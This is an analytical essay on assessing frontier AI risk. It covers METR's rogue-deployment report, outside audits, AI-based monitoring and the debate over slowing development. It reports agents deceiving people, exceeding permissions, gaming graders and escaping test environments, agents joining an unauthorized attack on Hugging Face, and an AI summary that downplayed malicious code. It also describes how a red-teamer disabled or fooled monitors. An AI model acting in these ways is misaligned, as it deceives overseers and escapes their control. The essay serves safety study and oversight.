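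The company also disclosed a failure that had nothing to do with a model's goals. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Tests of a filter provide no evidence about conversations that never pass through it. A safety case therefore needs continuing evidence that its conditions still hold, just as the shop needs to know that nobody has changed its refund limit.

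OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity describes what the model could do without safeguards, whereas Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains with safeguards in place, so one model could deserve both. Given the "Critical" rating, OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is safe because it lacks hacking skill, and has to rely on safeguards, restricted access and the model's behaviour.

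Google's October account of Gemini 4 Argon gives evidence mainly about the model's behaviour. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to exploit the way it was graded. This evidence too could be weaker if the model recognised that it was being tested.

Containment, the simplest claim about what a model cannot do, has become less certain too. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. This is a serious loss because developers use those environments to find out whether a model is safe enough to use outside them.

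### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Outside assessors can compare several companies and don't have to defend any of them. METR published the first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. They assessed whole companies instead of a single model at its release. This matters because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Anthropic, for example, has no plans to release the internal model it calls Model 2.

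METR asked whether AI agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It examined what the agents could do, whether they would try, and whether safeguards would stop them.

The agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, mainly where a computer could easily check progress. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves.

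METR judged whether agents would try mainly by looking at things they had done, and put little weight on artificial demonstrations. It recorded 44 incidents from the companies' private disclosures, cheating in METR's own tests, and public documents such as system cards. It rated each incident by how far the agent had exceeded its permission and how much it had tried to hide. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

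These incidents are good evidence that reckless action was a common problem in several companies' models. We can't tell from them how often it happened, because nobody counted the tasks that went well and some companies may have looked harder than others. They are weaker evidence that scheming was absent, since a model that schemed successfully would not have appeared in the collection.

To test the safeguards, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) lists some of the weaknesses he found, including overly broad permissions, cloud computing jobs that nobody monitored, and monitors that he could disable or fool with modest effort. If the monitors had also been able to read Rein's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. Monitoring a model's reasoning is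 less dependable with later models such as GPT-6 Astra, which rely less on written reasoning.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Less than two months later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. This wasn't quite what METR had described, because OpenAI had started those agents, but they organized on a large scale without permission.

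### What outside auditors can and cannot see

Outside auditors have used their access to criticize a developer's safety claims. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticized for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence that appeared after the model's release supported that conclusion.

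METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.6. The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, even though they found several of the supporting claims weak. Their confidence came partly from weeks of public use without a major incident, which is reasonable evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Developers can get this evidence only after release, so relying on it means using the public as part of the test.

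These reviews began as practice for possible future obligations. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's models from the summer of 2025, and both METR and colleagues inside the company reviewed it. Reviewers of later reports have seen unredacted versions, and Anthropic asks them whether its redactions are appropriate. So the public can at least learn that an outsider has read what the company removed.

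The company still decides whom to invite and which questions to allow. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's account before it was published and weren't asked to confirm it. At first they had only two days on the premises. They returned twice after questioning how OpenAI had selected the data and whether it was complete, and received a fuller set of records on the last visit. If they had stopped after the first visit, they might not have known how much was missing.

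METR takes no payment from the companies for this work, but it accepts free use of their models. It used about $400,000 worth of free credits on the Hugging Face investigation alone. Refusing fees removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies to grant it access. Auditors with deep access can also become targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive.

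Outside tests still find faults that companies have missed. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that companies regularly give outsiders evidence about internal incidents, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the companies' research. It also calls for examining whether training hides signs of worse misalignment. A single review before release probably wouldn't settle any of these questions.

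### Using AI to check AI

People can't read everything that agents write, so developers and auditors use other models to read it. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 did much of the monitoring. An older model is less likely than a copy of the new model to share the new model's faults, but it is also less likely to understand what the new model is doing.

A shared flaw limits the benefit of adding monitors, as it does with redundant computers that vote on a result. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful acts, and half of those misses come from a flaw they all share, adding monitors cannot bring the combined miss rate below 5%.

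Anthropic considered whether its monitors might deliberately protect Mythos Preview. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, choosing some at random or by keyword so that the selection didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of tampering. They also gave monitors opportunities to overlook bad behaviour by a copy of themselves, and saw nothing worrying. But another AI, Opus 4.6, did most of the grading in that experiment, and Anthropic thought the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

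In the Hugging Face investigation, an AI checker seems to have shared a fault with the AI it was checking. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private project and described the change as harmless. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that summarized the incident for Wijk and colleagues did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked another AI analyst to review the summary. The second analyst suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, because the other agents on the message board had approved it. Wijk and colleagues had no specific evidence that either analyst meant to mislead them, but the second check made the account worse, and they noticed only because they examined this case themselves.

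They also needed AI, because people could not have read the underlying records in the time available. Their AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes.

Safety research has the same problem. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that there is a real chance of automating this research safely, but many ways to fail. People can judge research by examining either the result or the process that produced it. Experiments are easier to judge than theoretical arguments, because other researchers can repeat them to see whether a method works. Carlsmith therefore suggests automating experimental work first and using it to learn how far people can trust AI on the harder questions. For example, researchers could train models to sabotage research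 deliberately and measure how often reviewers catch them.

This order seems right, though it leaves a gap where the danger is greatest. An experiment can show that a method controls today's models, but it's partly a theoretical question whether the method will control a system that could defeat its developers. If people can't judge the answer, they have to trust either the AI that produced it or the AI that checked it.

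### What companies have promised and what the law requires

Outside audits have depended largely on companies' goodwill, but that is changing, at least formally. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September.

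Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027, so the auditors will be in place before anyone has settled what those controls must include. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules, but without a common standard, a company with lax rules could do as well in an audit as one with strict rules. Companies also choose which auditors to hire, and they could favour lenient ones.

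Illinois has gone further by becoming the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A legal duty is harder for developers to abandon than a promise. But if the time horizon of AI agents keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold between one annual audit and the next. An audit of how a company tests, monitors and corrects its models would therefore stay useful longer than an audit of only a particular model, which would soon be out of date.

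### The case for slowing down and the case against

If checking that an AI is safe takes longer than building it, a developer can build more slowly. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* calls for a slower pace, partly because of the limits of safety assurance.

Anthropic's August assessment covered the period up to July 15, and METR's review of its section on automated research appeared nearly four months after that date, on November 5. At the current rate, agents' time horizons would have doubled in between. Even if the reviewers were entirely right about July's models, the public could learn little from their conclusion about the models in use by November. Anthropic wrote in April that it would have to speed up its safety work to keep risks low. Slowing the growth of capability would also help safety work keep up, but Axios reported in August that the company was not slowing development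 broadly.

A slowdown would have to cover training and internal use, not just releases, because models can be dangerous while only their developers are using them, as METR has argued since January 2025. Training and internal use are also the hardest for outsiders to see.

The main objection to slowing down is that a careful company may let a less careful one take the lead. The careful company would also lose some of its ability to study the most capable systems and to defend others against them. An agreement among companies or governments would avoid this, but its members would have to check that nobody was secretly training a more capable model. If developers kept buying chips during a pause, their models could improve suddenly when it ended, which would be harder to manage than steady progress.

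Slowing down also does direct harm by delaying medicines, scientific discoveries and repairs to insecure software. On the earlier valuation, reducing the chance of a permanent loss of control by one percentage point would be worth $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of what the world produces in a year. That would justify a considerable delay. But nobody can show whether a given delay would reduce the risk by one point, a hundredth of a point or not at all, so neither supporters nor opponents of a slower pace can prove their case.

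A slowdown would achieve little if developers spent it repeating existing tests, because even tripling the number of failure-free trials lowers the upper bound on a failure rate only to a third. It would be much more useful if researchers had time to find out why models act recklessly and to build controls that work even if a model doesn't cooperate, and if outsiders could test those controls before the next model arrives. The case for a slower pace is therefore strongest when developers commit in advance to what they must be able to show before they speed up again.
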